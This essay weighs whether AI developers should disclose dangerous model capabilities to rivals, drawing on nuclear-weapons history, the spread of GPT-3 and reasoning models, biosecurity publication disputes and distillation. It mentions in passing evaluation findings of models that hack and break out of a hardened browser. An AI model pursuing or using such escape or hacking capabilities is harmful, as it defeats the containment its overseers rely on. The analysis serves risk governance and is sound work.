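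Historians still argue over whether waiting would have set America back much. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, noted that the Soviet bomb of 1955 came 20 months after the first American one that an aircraft could carry. He thought the United States might have missed an opportunity to head off the race. He estimated that if the country had started in earnest only after the Soviet test of August 1953, and had then worked at its actual pace, it would have reached the equivalent of Mike in April 1956, five months after the Soviet bomb. Galison and Bernstein decline to pursue this counterfactual.

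Proof that a capability is achievable helps a rival most if the rival would otherwise have given up. Two of the American physicists who worked on the hydrogen bomb disagreed about how much luck its design had required. In 1952 Hans Bethe wrote that the successful design had come from a series of accidents, and that the discouraging calculations of 1950 "would have led nearly every scientist to give up". Edward Teller, who shared the credit for the design, thought it followed naturally from earlier work. If Bethe was right, a rival that made the same calculations would probably quit unless it knew that somebody had found a way, so a test would be very valuable to it. If Teller was right, the rival would reach the design anyway and learn little from the test. A developer considering whether to disclose an AI capability faces the same uncertainty about whether its own route was obvious or lucky.

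The response that is easiest to trace in this history was American. According to Galison and Bernstein, the hydrogen bomb became a major issue for American scientists only after the Soviet Union had tested its first fission bomb in August 1949 and some advisers had proposed a crash programme. Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would pursue it. The Americans already knew that fission bombs worked, but they learned something about the Soviet Union from the test. This makes it a case of signalling, and it spurred the country that was ahead.

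Bostrom uses the same weapons to argue that a leader should sometimes hold back. If a country can keep secret at most about one generation of weapons beyond its rival's level, developing new generations faster does not lengthen its lead, and both countries reach the more destructive weapons sooner. On this view, the leader creates the hazard by building a weapon, and a disclosure policy can only limit how fast the weapon spreads.

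### GPT-3 and reasoning models

Language models are a closer parallel, with more exact dates. In May 2020 OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with ten times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the largest comparable model before it. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 set of case studies from Rethink Priorities, traced how other organisations came to have similar models. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, produced a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3 was OPT-175B, which Meta released in May 2022, 23 months after the paper.

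The strongest competitors, DeepMind and Google's other AI teams, already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3. According to Rethink Priorities, they seemed to lack the insight that such a model would be so useful, and that the gains from making models larger were so predictable. In the terms of the investment example, GPT-3 raised their odds and their estimate of the prize, while their costs were never the obstacle. The study ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first among the things that sped up the spread of such models, ahead of donated computing power and free software for training. Interest surged more when people began to post on Twitter what they had made with GPT-3 than when the paper appeared.

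GPT-3 changed what DeepMind and Google did, even though some of the best-informed people in the field worked there in 2020. This counts against Paul Christiano's argument that published results mostly inform outsiders. His argument is stronger when rivals already have models like the sender's and only need to test them.

Other developers knew that such models were possible but still couldn't build them, mainly because they lacked computing power and secondarily because they lacked expertise. Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that, in the two years after the paper, the only publicly known developers of such models were AI companies with more than $10 million in capital, or partnerships that included one. Disclosure therefore speeds up the few rivals that already have the means the most, and these are usually the rivals whose models a warning is meant to make safer.

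Publication dates can make catching up look slower than it was. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 but described it publicly only a year later, so an outsider comparing publication dates would have put the lag at 19 months instead of seven. Meta's 23-month lag also overstates how hard the work was. Its project took about 78 days, and it released the model four months after training ended. Roughly 16 of the 23 months had passed before Meta started, and they reflect how long it took someone with enough money to want a copy.

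Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer, spread faster. OpenAI previewed its first, o1, on 12 September 2024. It did not publish the training method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, but reported that performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. OpenAI had thus disclosed little more than that the capability was achievable and the general direction to pursue. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model ten weeks later, on 20 November. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months after OpenAI's preview, with its weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

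### Separating the announcement from parallel work

Ten weeks is hardly enough time to start such a project from nothing, and DeepSeek had already published research on reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning in February 2024. The dates are consistent with DeepSeek developing R1 even without OpenAI's announcement, but also with the announcement persuading it to use far more computing power on a method it had tried only on a small scale.

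The GPT-3 case has the same difficulty. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at DeepMind, recalled that colleagues there had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, partly for work on safety, and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". News can lead a company to speed up a project it has already started, and outsiders see little evidence of this effect.

One way to estimate the effect is to compare GPT-3's publication date with when the field would otherwise have expected a similar model, but the result depends heavily on the method. The average trend in computing power used for training gives an expected date of June 2022, 25 months after the GPT-3 paper. But the most ambitious models of the period often used about ten times as much computing power as the trend predicted, and allowing for that gives July 2020, two months after the paper. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory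 guessed that GPT-3 led other companies to pursue similar models about a year sooner.

Rethink Priorities estimates that, if OpenAI had not published, another developer would have discovered a model as capable as GPT-3, or the scaling laws behind it, about six months later. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how performance improves as models grow. The 90% confidence interval is one to 18 months, so the publication may have mattered a lot or hardly at all.

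Evidence of what rivals planned before the announcement, such as budgets, staffing and the dates of training runs, would settle such questions. Historians of the Soviet bomb had to wait decades for the archives to open, and AI companies have no reason to open theirs.

Even a reliable estimate for GPT-3 would not apply neatly to a dangerous-capability finding. The GPT-3 paper described the model's size, design and training data, so rivals could learn from it how to build such a model as well as that it was possible. A developer sharing a dangerous-capability finding can reveal that the capability is achievable without explaining how to achieve it. Prior expectations have also changed. After years in which models kept getting better at hacking, few leading developers in 2026 would put the odds of building a stronger one as low as 30%. If a rival in the investment example starts at 80%, a disclosure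 that raises the odds to 90% changes its decision only if the prize is between about 11 and 12.5. Learning only that the capability is achievable adds little for such a rival, but details of how strong the capability is, and of the methods and tests, could change its plans.

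## What biosecurity learned from hazardous publications

Biologists have argued about whether to publish dangerous findings since at least 2001, when a team in Australia published a result that some experts thought should have been withheld. Several similar disputes have followed. Any harm or benefit from the older publications has had years to appear, so those cases are better evidence about disclosure than anything that has yet happened between AI companies.

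### Mousepox

The Australian team wanted to control house mice with a virus that would make them infertile. While trying to overcome the animals' resistance to mousepox, which doesn't make people ill, the researchers made a strain that killed the mice it infected, and ordinary vaccines did not save them. Mousepox is closely related to smallpox, so people feared that somebody could change smallpox in the same way.

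Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw, who did the work, consulted colleagues and two smallpox experts, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner. None of them saw a reason to suppress the result. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the head of CSIRO, the national research agency behind the project, then consulted the Australian government, which did not object because the work had not broken the treaty against biological weapons. The work met that standard easily, since the treaty forbids making weapons and has no rule about publishing peaceful research.

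The government's side also had a better argument, which Lewis and colleagues report. Another laboratory might make the same change to a contagious virus without considering the possible consequences, and a published warning could prevent that. Bob Seamark, the head of the research centre, wrote in *Cutting edge* (2001), "We chose total disclosure". He expected trouble with scientists, sponsors and the public, and added that "only time will tell" whether the decision was right.

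Critics replied that information about how to manipulate smallpox could only endanger people. Another group at the same institution objected that the outcome was predictable and nobody should have attempted the experiment. Jackson pointed out that four earlier papers on related viruses had described a similar effect. If so, expert virologists learned little from the paper. But many people who would never have read the earlier papers learned from the news coverage which result to look for.

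The public reaction was so fierce that CSIRO stopped its staff from giving interviews. CSIRO later ended the project, a promising attempt at pest control, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But some experts credited the paper with showing that a vaccine alone might not be enough against smallpox, and with prompting work on drugs. That benefit took years to arrive. When Buller, whose team in St Louis was developing treatments, described the work at a conference in Geneva, there was another dispute, over whether he was helping terrorists. He replied that "all this stuff was already out there" except the treatment, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists research antidotes to super mousepox virus*.

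There is no public evidence that anyone has used the mousepox result to make a weapon. This is only mildly reassuring, because a weapons programme would be secret and smallpox virus is extremely hard to get.

In 2003 the editors of leading journals agreed that they should modify or refuse a paper if its potential harm outweighed its benefits. They rarely found that it did. Satyanarayana (2011), in *Dual dual-use research of concern*, reports that *Nature* and its sister journals received about 74,000 biology papers between 2004 and 2008 and judged that 28 of them might help attackers, and that no journal had yet rejected a paper on security grounds.

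### Bird flu

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made the H5N1 bird flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread from one person to another. Fouchier called the new strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" (quoted in Murdock and Koepsell, 2014, *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*). Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by another method. The fact that this could be done was therefore public before anyone in government had considered whether to make it public.

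The two teams had sent papers to *Science* and *Nature*. White House security staff saw the manuscripts and were worried, and the US health department sought advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whose members had security clearance. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals print the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Researchers and health officials who needed the details would get them separately. The journals agreed, but *Science* wanted a written plan from the government for supplying the missing details to every responsible scientist who asked.

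The government could not produce a system for sharing the details. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, that "there wasn't a good international mechanism for forwarding the details" and that no agency was willing to take on the job. In February 2012, a meeting of 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries at the World Health Organization called for full publication. The Dutch government complicated matters further by requiring an export licence for Fouchier's manuscript.

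The board met again in March to consider revised papers, a classified briefing and clarifications from the scientists. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some changes. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to cause harm soon, the data might help health agencies spot dangerous strains in birds, and other countries would resent an American decision to hold back information about a disease they were fighting. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse immediately, while the benefits would come slowly if at all, since agencies could not yet detect a dangerous strain quickly enough to act on the data. They also thought focusing on the laboratory mutations might distract agencies from others that mattered more.

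By the time of the vote, the board had become less worried about the papers and had learned that there was no alternative to full publication. The vote is often described as a victory for openness, but some of the twelve might have voted to use a secure channel if the government had built one in those four months.

US officials accepted the advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers had agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. A few dozen specialists who knew one another could evidently pause their work, but it was harder for the country that had paid for the work to control it. Murdock and Koepsell report that Fouchier said he "would not be silenced by the Americans anymore" and continued with European Union money.

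The board returned to the question in November 2012. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) named four features that might justify changing the content, timing or audience of a publication:

1. The research produces a strain that could do substantial harm.
2. The harm could come soon.
3. Countermeasures are missing, weak or scarce.
4. Misuse would need little further information, and only skills and materials that are easy to get.

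A paper need not have all four features, and one severe feature could be decisive. The list also includes a sensible reason for delay, to wait until countermeasures exist. But the board admitted that such decisions "ultimately depend upon informed but subjective judgments" and left the design of a secure channel to others.

Biosecurity also learned to review hazardous research early. Dozens of people may have seen a manuscript by the time it reaches an editor, and a public dispute over suppressing it draws attention to its contents. *H5N1* (Ehrlich 2014), a retired judge's criticism of the process, adds that the review board's secret meetings led to leaks and false reports, which members could not correct without breaking their oaths. US policy therefore moved towards reviewing experiments before funding them. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*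 (Epstein 2025) traces these rules up to 2024 and notes their main gap, that they cover only government-funded research.

### Botulinum toxin H

Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known, and governments keep stocks of antitoxin in case someone uses the toxin as a weapon. Doctors in the United States had treatments for all seven known types. In October 2013 Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health announced that they had found an eighth type, H, in a sample from a sick baby. They reported that the existing antitoxins did not work against it.

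Arnon persuaded the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to publish the papers without the toxin's genetic sequence, which the journal would normally have required. The editors said they did so because no antitoxin existed yet. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, most of whom had dealt with such papers as editors or advisers, wrote in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use* (2013) that they knew of no earlier case in which a life-science journal had left something out for security reasons.

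Not everyone thought this was the right compromise. One of the journal's reviewers agreed that releasing the sequence at once was too risky, but thought the paper had little value without it and urged waiting a year or two, then publishing everything. Even Fouchier asked Branswell, a health journalist, "Why rush now?" The journal's deputy editor answered that the discovery was important enough that other scientists should know about it.

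Other toxin researchers knew of the claim that type H was a new type of botulinum toxin, but they could not check it. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher in Hannover, asked for the sequence several times and says that Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Eric Johnson, who had studied the toxin in Wisconsin for 30 years, wrote to the journal that other laboratories could not judge the claim without the materials. Both suspected that type H might not be a new type.

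Arnon also withheld the bacteria. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the strain in 2011 and received it in January 2014. Federal scientists wanted to test the stockpiled antitoxin against it. Nearly every official at a May 2012 meeting asked for it, and that September one of them wrote that he would "simply declare defeat". The California department had told journalists that it kept the sequence secret at the request of federal agencies, but later admitted that this was untrue.

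In less than a year, by December 2014, CDC scientists had found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that the standard antitoxin neutralised it. Federal scientists published the sequence that month because it no longer seemed dangerous, and the full study came out in June 2015. Its lead author, Susan Maslanka, guessed that the California researchers had got a different result because they used an older and possibly weaker antitoxin, according to CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota.

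The team publicly announced that a deadly toxin could evade treatment but gave almost nobody enough information to respond. For more than two years, the US government did not know whether its antitoxin stockpile would work against the toxin. For over a year, everyone else, including anyone who might want to exploit the weakness, had reason to think it would not. If the claim had been right, withholding the information would also have slowed the search for an antitoxin.

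Most of the delay happened because Arnon didn't send the bacteria to the CDC in 2011, which he could have done while still keeping the sequence out of the journal. He was also afraid that a public records request or a hacker would expose the sequence, and had his team delete emails that might contain it. His department defended its caution by saying that it rarely found anything important to national security and that there was no immediate threat, as Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported.

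Paul Keim, who had chaired the NSABB during the bird flu dispute, praised the team for noticing the danger and the journal for publishing the warning without the sequence. But he thought that other laboratories should have had the strain sooner, perhaps before publication, and that the sequence could have been shared with them under confidentiality agreements. To stop researchers from using security as an excuse to keep competitors out, he suggested that a neutral third party hold such data, or that secrecy expire on a set date.

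### When alarm feeds a weapons programme

The mousepox and bird flu papers contained results that someone could have used to do harm. In two older cases, the harm supposedly came from expressions of alarm with no technical information. Lewis and colleagues mention both in a single sentence, and the evidence for them is uneven.

In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, the Western powers and others renounced biological warfare. Lewis and colleagues, citing a history of biological weapons programmes, write that Japan took this as a sign that those powers thought the weapons useful. The argument usually goes back to Shiro Ishii, the army doctor who built Japan's programme and reportedly told his superiors that nobody would bother to ban a weapon that did not work. He may well have said so, but he was asking for money and would have used any argument that helped. His programme grew in the 1930s, when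 Japan was occupying Manchuria and its army had many other reasons to want new weapons. The ban probably helped him sell the idea, but it is much harder to show that Japan would have had no programme without it.

The other case concerns al-Qaeda, and the evidence is better because it comes from inside the organisation. After the Taliban lost Kabul in 2001, an American reporter obtained a computer that al-Qaeda had used there. It contained an April 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, later Osama bin Laden's successor, who wrote that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when its enemy kept expressing concern about how easily people could make them. This is very direct evidence of an attention hazard. But Zawahiri was trying to persuade a colleague and may have exaggerated, and al-Qaeda had already been interested in other weapons of mass destruction.

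Holtcamp notes that al-Qaeda is believed to have sought a biological weapon without success, and that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed with anthrax and botulinum toxin despite its wealth and scientists. Alarm can give a group the idea of seeking such a weapon without giving it the skill to make one. A state can hire people with that skill, so Japan's case is more worrying, even though the evidence for it is weaker.

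### Three principles and a rule about rediscovery

Lewis and colleagues draw three principles from mousepox, bird flu and botulinum toxin H.

Lewis and colleagues advise anticipating the hazard first, before the experiment if possible. Official lists of dangerous organisms help, but harmless-looking work can matter too. Holtcamp gives the example of Arthur Galston, whose 1943 botany thesis was about making plants flower sooner. No committee would have stopped it, but military researchers later used its findings to develop the defoliant Agent Orange. Lewis and colleagues therefore suggest asking how much a result adds to what is already available, whether it could replace a resource attackers lack, and whether a technique that is about to become cheap will make it more dangerous. If the answer is uncertain, they recommend caution, because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than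 overestimating it. But they add that information that clears up the uncertainty is then very valuable, and in the botulinum case Arnon withheld that information.

The next principle is to start from the worst plausible outcome and compare how much the information would help good and bad actors. For botulinum toxin H, the worst outcome was a new terrorist weapon, but it would have been hard to spread widely, and fast testing would have brought large benefits. Lewis and colleagues think this favoured at least limited disclosure. For mousepox, the worst outcome was a smallpox epidemic that vaccines could not stop, so publishing needed stronger reasons.

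The last principle is to disclose in whatever way puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage. Scientists can decide who receives the information, how much detail to give and what to emphasise, rather than choosing only between openness and secrecy. They might let only verified people see the data, or publish a result without pointing out how someone could misuse it. Bird flu remains a hard case because Lewis and colleagues count nature as a bad actor, and withholding the mutations to avoid helping a terrorist might let the virus evolve unnoticed.

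They also give a rule for information that is easy to rediscover. Sharing it is fairly safe if the likely bad actors are few and sophisticated, because they probably know it already or soon will, but risky if they are many and unsophisticated, because most of them would never have found it on their own.

A small calculation makes the rule clearer. Suppose that there are $N$ potential misusers, that each has a probability $q$ of finding the information alone, and that each could use it, once known, with probability $u$. Disclosure then adds on average

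$$N \, u \, (1 - q)$$

capable misusers. With three state programmes, each with $q$ and $u$ of 0.9, it adds 0.27. With a thousand amateurs, each with a 1% chance of finding the information and a 1% chance of being able to use it, it adds 9.9. If only one amateur in ten thousand could use the information, the figure falls to about 0.1, and the states are the larger worry again. Bank software and nuclear weapons lie at opposite ends of this range, in an example that Lewis and colleagues give, because one person can exploit a flaw in a banking program but only a state can build a bomb from perfect instructions.

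### Mirror life and DNA screening

Two recent warnings followed these principles more closely than the earlier ones did, in opposite ways.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria (Adamala et al., *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Many biological molecules can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, and all known life uses the same form of each kind. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The scientists feared that immune systems, which work partly by recognising molecular shapes, would fail to notice it, and that it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. They thought that nobody could make one for at least ten years. They recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence of safety emerged, and published a supporting technical report of about 300 pages. Some of them had previously hoped to make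 mirror cells themselves.

The public warning about mirror cells fully disclosed an idea that few people had considered dangerous, so it carried the same risk as the talk that caught Zawahiri's attention. It was a reasonable gamble, partly because a terrorist cannot do much with an idea that the best laboratories need a decade to carry out, and funders can refuse to pay for the work in that time. The scientists who might otherwise have built the organism with good intentions most needed the warning, and there were too many of them, in too many countries, to tell in private. They also had little to lose by stopping, since the most promising medical uses need only mirror molecules, not a living mirror cell. It is not yet possible to know whether a government will one day see the warning as a suggestion.

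Microsoft researchers found a problem that could be fixed, and they handled it more like a software flaw. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences, such as the gene for a toxin. In 2023 a team including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, found that freely available AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the software often failed to recognise them. The team tested this on a computer and made none of the toxins.

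Wittmann and colleagues first disclosed the flaw in DNA-screening software to a small group, including makers of the software, companies that sell DNA and government officials, who spent months developing and installing better detection. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, reports that the updated software caught on average about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. The article describes the flaw, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation, holds the sensitive data and methods and checks who is asking for them and why. The arrangement also provides for releasing the material once it is no longer hazardous.

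This is very close to what Keim had proposed ten years earlier, with a third party holding the data and a way for the secrecy to end. It also provided a channel that existed before publication, which the bird flu board had lacked. Some of the firms that received the details compete for customers, but a better toxin filter gave none of them a new product to race for. The public also learned about a gap that nobody had entirely closed, as the remaining 3% shows.

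### How much of this applies to rival AI developers

Rival AI developers are an easy case under the rule about rediscovery. They are few and highly skilled, and those near the frontier would probably find a dangerous capability themselves. They may even acquire it by accident while improving a model at something else, as Moonshot did with hacking, whereas a terrorist does not become able to make a pandemic virus this way. A warning may therefore inform a company like Moonshot more about what its models can already do than about what it could build.

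But the rule counts only the people who receive the information. If a warned company builds the capability and then publishes the model's weights, thousands of unskilled people can use the model, which is much more useful than the information. In the calculation above, $N$ goes from three to thousands, and $u$ also rises because the model supplies skill that its users lack. A warning that is safe to send to three expert companies may therefore not be safe if one of them will release the resulting model to everybody.

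Lewis and colleagues' last principle is also difficult to apply because it depends on telling good actors from bad ones. The firms that repaired the DNA screening software had no use for a toxin, but a competing AI company or a foreign government may be both a good actor and a bad one. The sender therefore has to decide what to share by how the information could be used. Containment methods are mostly useful for safety, while the prompts and tools that drew out the dangerous capability are useful for both safety and misuse.

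A larger difference is that AI companies can profit from a dangerous capability, for example by selling a model that finds software flaws. A virologist who read Fouchier's paper could not sell an airborne flu virus, and most people who heard about mirror bacteria had no reason to want them. Showing that something is possible is therefore probably more harmful between AI developers than the biological cases suggest, and a long pause among competitors is harder to arrange than the flu researchers' pause was.

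Botulinum toxin H is still a close parallel, because an AI developer can also be sincerely wrong about a finding. Arnon's team could have settled the question by sending a sample of bacteria to another laboratory. An AI company will not send its weights to a competitor, but it can let an outside tester examine the model, as OpenAI did with SecureBio, and it can do so before announcing anything. The tester should be able to run its own experiments, because Maslanka's team at the CDC found the mistake by using a different antitoxin and could not have found it by rereading the Californian data.

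In AI, nobody has a journal editor's power to hold up publication. Fouchier's bird flu manuscript waited for months while a board, two governments and a journal argued about it, because he needed the journal to publish it. OpenAI announced its finding about Astra on its own website within a day. The American rules that came out of that dispute would not have covered a similar private company's biological research either, unless it had government funding.

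The NSABB's list of four features could still help a developer review its own announcement, but whether the fourth feature applies depends on who reads it. A statement that a model can break into a hardened browser gives a terrorist very little, because he would still have to train the model. A rival developer with enough chips, data and engineers already has nearly everything else it needs to train one.

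## What a rival would find out without being told

A rival with the chips, data and engineers to build a dangerous capability may already know about it, in which case an announcement changes little. An announcement should be judged by how much more the rival knows afterward than it would have found out anyway. Lewis and colleagues' rule that a few sophisticated actors probably know a hazardous fact, or soon will, suggests that the difference is often small between AI developers, though it depends on the fact.

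A rival may know that some model can break out of a hardened browser without knowing that its own model can. Anyone who followed OpenAI's posts about Astra and its later launch of two more models rated Critical knew by late November 2026 that a model could reach that level. If Google had then found the same ability in an unreleased model, a one-line announcement would have encouraged hardly anyone. But a warning would still have been useful to a company that had never tested its own model for the ability.

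### Tests, published reports and spies

Besides testing its own models, a rival can pay for access to the sender's once they are on sale and run ExploitBench or a private test on them. The results may understate a model's ability because the developer's safeguards refuse some requests. But if a model writes other programs and refuses to write exploits, a rival can guess that its maker considers exploits dangerous, though not whether the model is good at writing them. Rivals could draw similar conclusions from OpenAI's plan to restrict Astra's strongest cyber functions to a few testers. They cannot run such tests on an unreleased model, so a finding about one stays new to them for longer.

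Developers' system cards usually disclose that a model has a dangerous capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out what its member companies think they should publish about biological tests, including the kind of test, the main results and the general level of risk before and after safeguards. The companies would share complete threat models and elicitation details only with trusted contacts, who can include other developers. Once a model has crossed a threshold, they may choose to publish little more than the overall risk level. A rival that isn't a trusted contact therefore learns that the capability is achievable but gets little help in testing for it.

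The law requires some of these reports. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They may leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or national security. They send summaries for models used only internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts these from public records requests. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks if a model meets the criteria for systemic risk, and the Commission must publish a list of such models. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report by the time of release and, in some cases, to publish a summary.

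Neither law gives competitors the test results of an unreleased model, so neither would have made OpenAI's finding about Astra public in August. But a developer that is a month away from releasing a model in California can choose only whether its rivals learn the main result now or in a month.

Leaks and spying can reveal information about unreleased models, though it is patchy and sometimes wrong. Klaus Fuchs told the Soviet Union a good deal about early American work on the hydrogen bomb. According to Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), intelligence about the American work first interested the Soviets in such weapons, but their scientists worked in vain until early 1954 on a design like the one Edward Teller had first proposed. They knew the weapon was worth pursuing but lacked a workable method. Revealing the method to a rival in that position would help it enormously.

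### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the output of another, so it gives a rival some of the ability itself. Developers routinely distil their own models. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way, and that academics often distil companies' models for research.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, against the owners' terms of use. Their advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said that since at least late 2024 the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Some of the requests went through "transfer stations",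 a grey market of intermediaries that hides where users are. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They thought the Chinese government probably knew.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson attributed the country's progress to self-reliance and asked the United States to stop making false accusations (Rozen and Vicens, 2026, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of malicious copying of AI technology*). China's commerce ministry also rejected the charge about K3 and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

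Not every detail of the American accusation is sound. The agencies listed GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both Chinese models first came out. The agencies may have meant later updates. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year. Both companies would gain, however, if Washington acted against their Chinese competitors.

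If the agencies are broadly right, Chinese developers have queried the released American models millions of times and know them very well, but they may not know everything they have copied. The skills on the agencies' list for Moonshot include software engineering and mathematics but not hacking, which Moonshot's models picked up anyway. A company that acquires a dangerous ability by copying doesn't acquire the tests that led the original developer to guard against it. Distillation therefore does far more to reduce what the company would learn from proof that an ability is feasible than to reduce the value of a warning about it.

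Distillation also has limits. K3 remained far behind the best American models at hacking, even though Moonshot had allegedly trained it on output from one of them. The agencies now advise American companies to subtly alter a model's answers when they suspect a customer is distilling it. This would make a rival's picture of American models less reliable, but it would mislead honest testers whom a company mistook for distillers.

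### What a rival can infer from silence

Withholding a finding can also reveal it, if a rival notices the gap. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who had helped to discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, inferred a secret nuclear project from the missing papers in American journals. He joined the armed forces after Germany invaded in 1941 and kept looking for foreign research on uranium in his spare time. *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, a biographical entry on Encyclopedia.com, recounts that in 1941 and 1942 he wrote about his suspicions to Igor Kurchatov, his former teacher; to Sergei Kaftanov, the official in charge of wartime science; and finally to Stalin.

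Flerov was right. From the summer of 1940 a committee of American physicists had kept sensitive papers on fission out of the journals, and outsiders could easily see the gap. Time magazine reported that *The Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, had so little non-secret research to print that it was coming out once a month instead of twice.

It is less clear how much Flerov's letters achieved. Kaftanov later recalled them as one of the essential reasons for the Soviet programme, but a reviewer in The New York Review of Books doubted that the letter to Stalin would have been enough on its own. A Russian article from 2000 is entirely about distorted versions of the letters, so the popular story should be treated with care.

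Soviet spies had by then obtained much better evidence. In October 1941 Moscow received the MAUD report, in which a British committee concluded that a bomb was possible. Nobody acted on it. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian says this was because the German army was approaching Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin set up a project only in September 1942, after separate information had arrived about German work on a bomb. So a disclosure adds nothing only if the rival's decision-makers already have the information and believe it.

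How much a rival can infer from silence depends on the sender's habits. Suppose that a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a competitor's new model has crossed a threshold. The competitor publishes its test results 95% of the time when a model is below the threshold and 40% of the time when it is above. If it publishes nothing, the rival should raise its estimate to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = 75\%$$

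If the competitor usually published only half of its harmless results, the same silence would raise the estimate only to 23%.

The Frontier Model Forum's guidance makes it easier for rivals to infer findings from what a company doesn't publish. Some of the experts the Forum consulted want developers to publish more when they claim that a model lacks an ability, and developers may publish much less once a model has crossed a threshold. Rivals will notice if a company's reports suddenly become less detailed. California's law also gives rivals clues, because a company that redacts a report must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. A developer could hide its dangerous findings better by withholding harmless results too, but the public would then lose most of the benefit of the reports. A rival that infers a dangerous capability from missing details is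 encouraged to pursue it, but doesn't receive the tests or safeguards that a warning could have included.

### An illustrative formula

A simple formula puts these considerations together:

$$\text{net value} = (1 - k)(W - P) + S - M$$

$k$ is the chance that the rival already knows the bare fact, $W$ is the value of that fact as a warning, and $P$ is the harm it does by encouraging the rival. $S$ is the value of any tests and safeguards that the sender shares, and $M$ is the harm from details that help the rival replicate the capability. The formula multiplies $W - P$ by $1 - k$ because the bare fact matters only if the rival doesn't already know it. The units are arbitrary.

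| Disclosure | $W$ | $P$ | $S$ | $M$ | Net value at $k = 0$ | Net value at $k = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact, tests and safeguards | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Bare fact alone | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −0.4 |
| The same package, with too much detail | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | −3 | −1.4 |
| A fact that warns more than it encourages | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.4 |

With the numbers in the top row, the sender gains nothing by telling a rival that knows nothing, because the net harm of the bare fact cancels the benefit of the safeguards. If the rival very probably knows already, most of that harm has already happened and the safeguards still help. When the fact warns more than it encourages, the sender should speak early, because the message loses value with each month in which the rival might find out for itself. When the fact encourages more than it warns, it is never worth sending without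 the safeguards.

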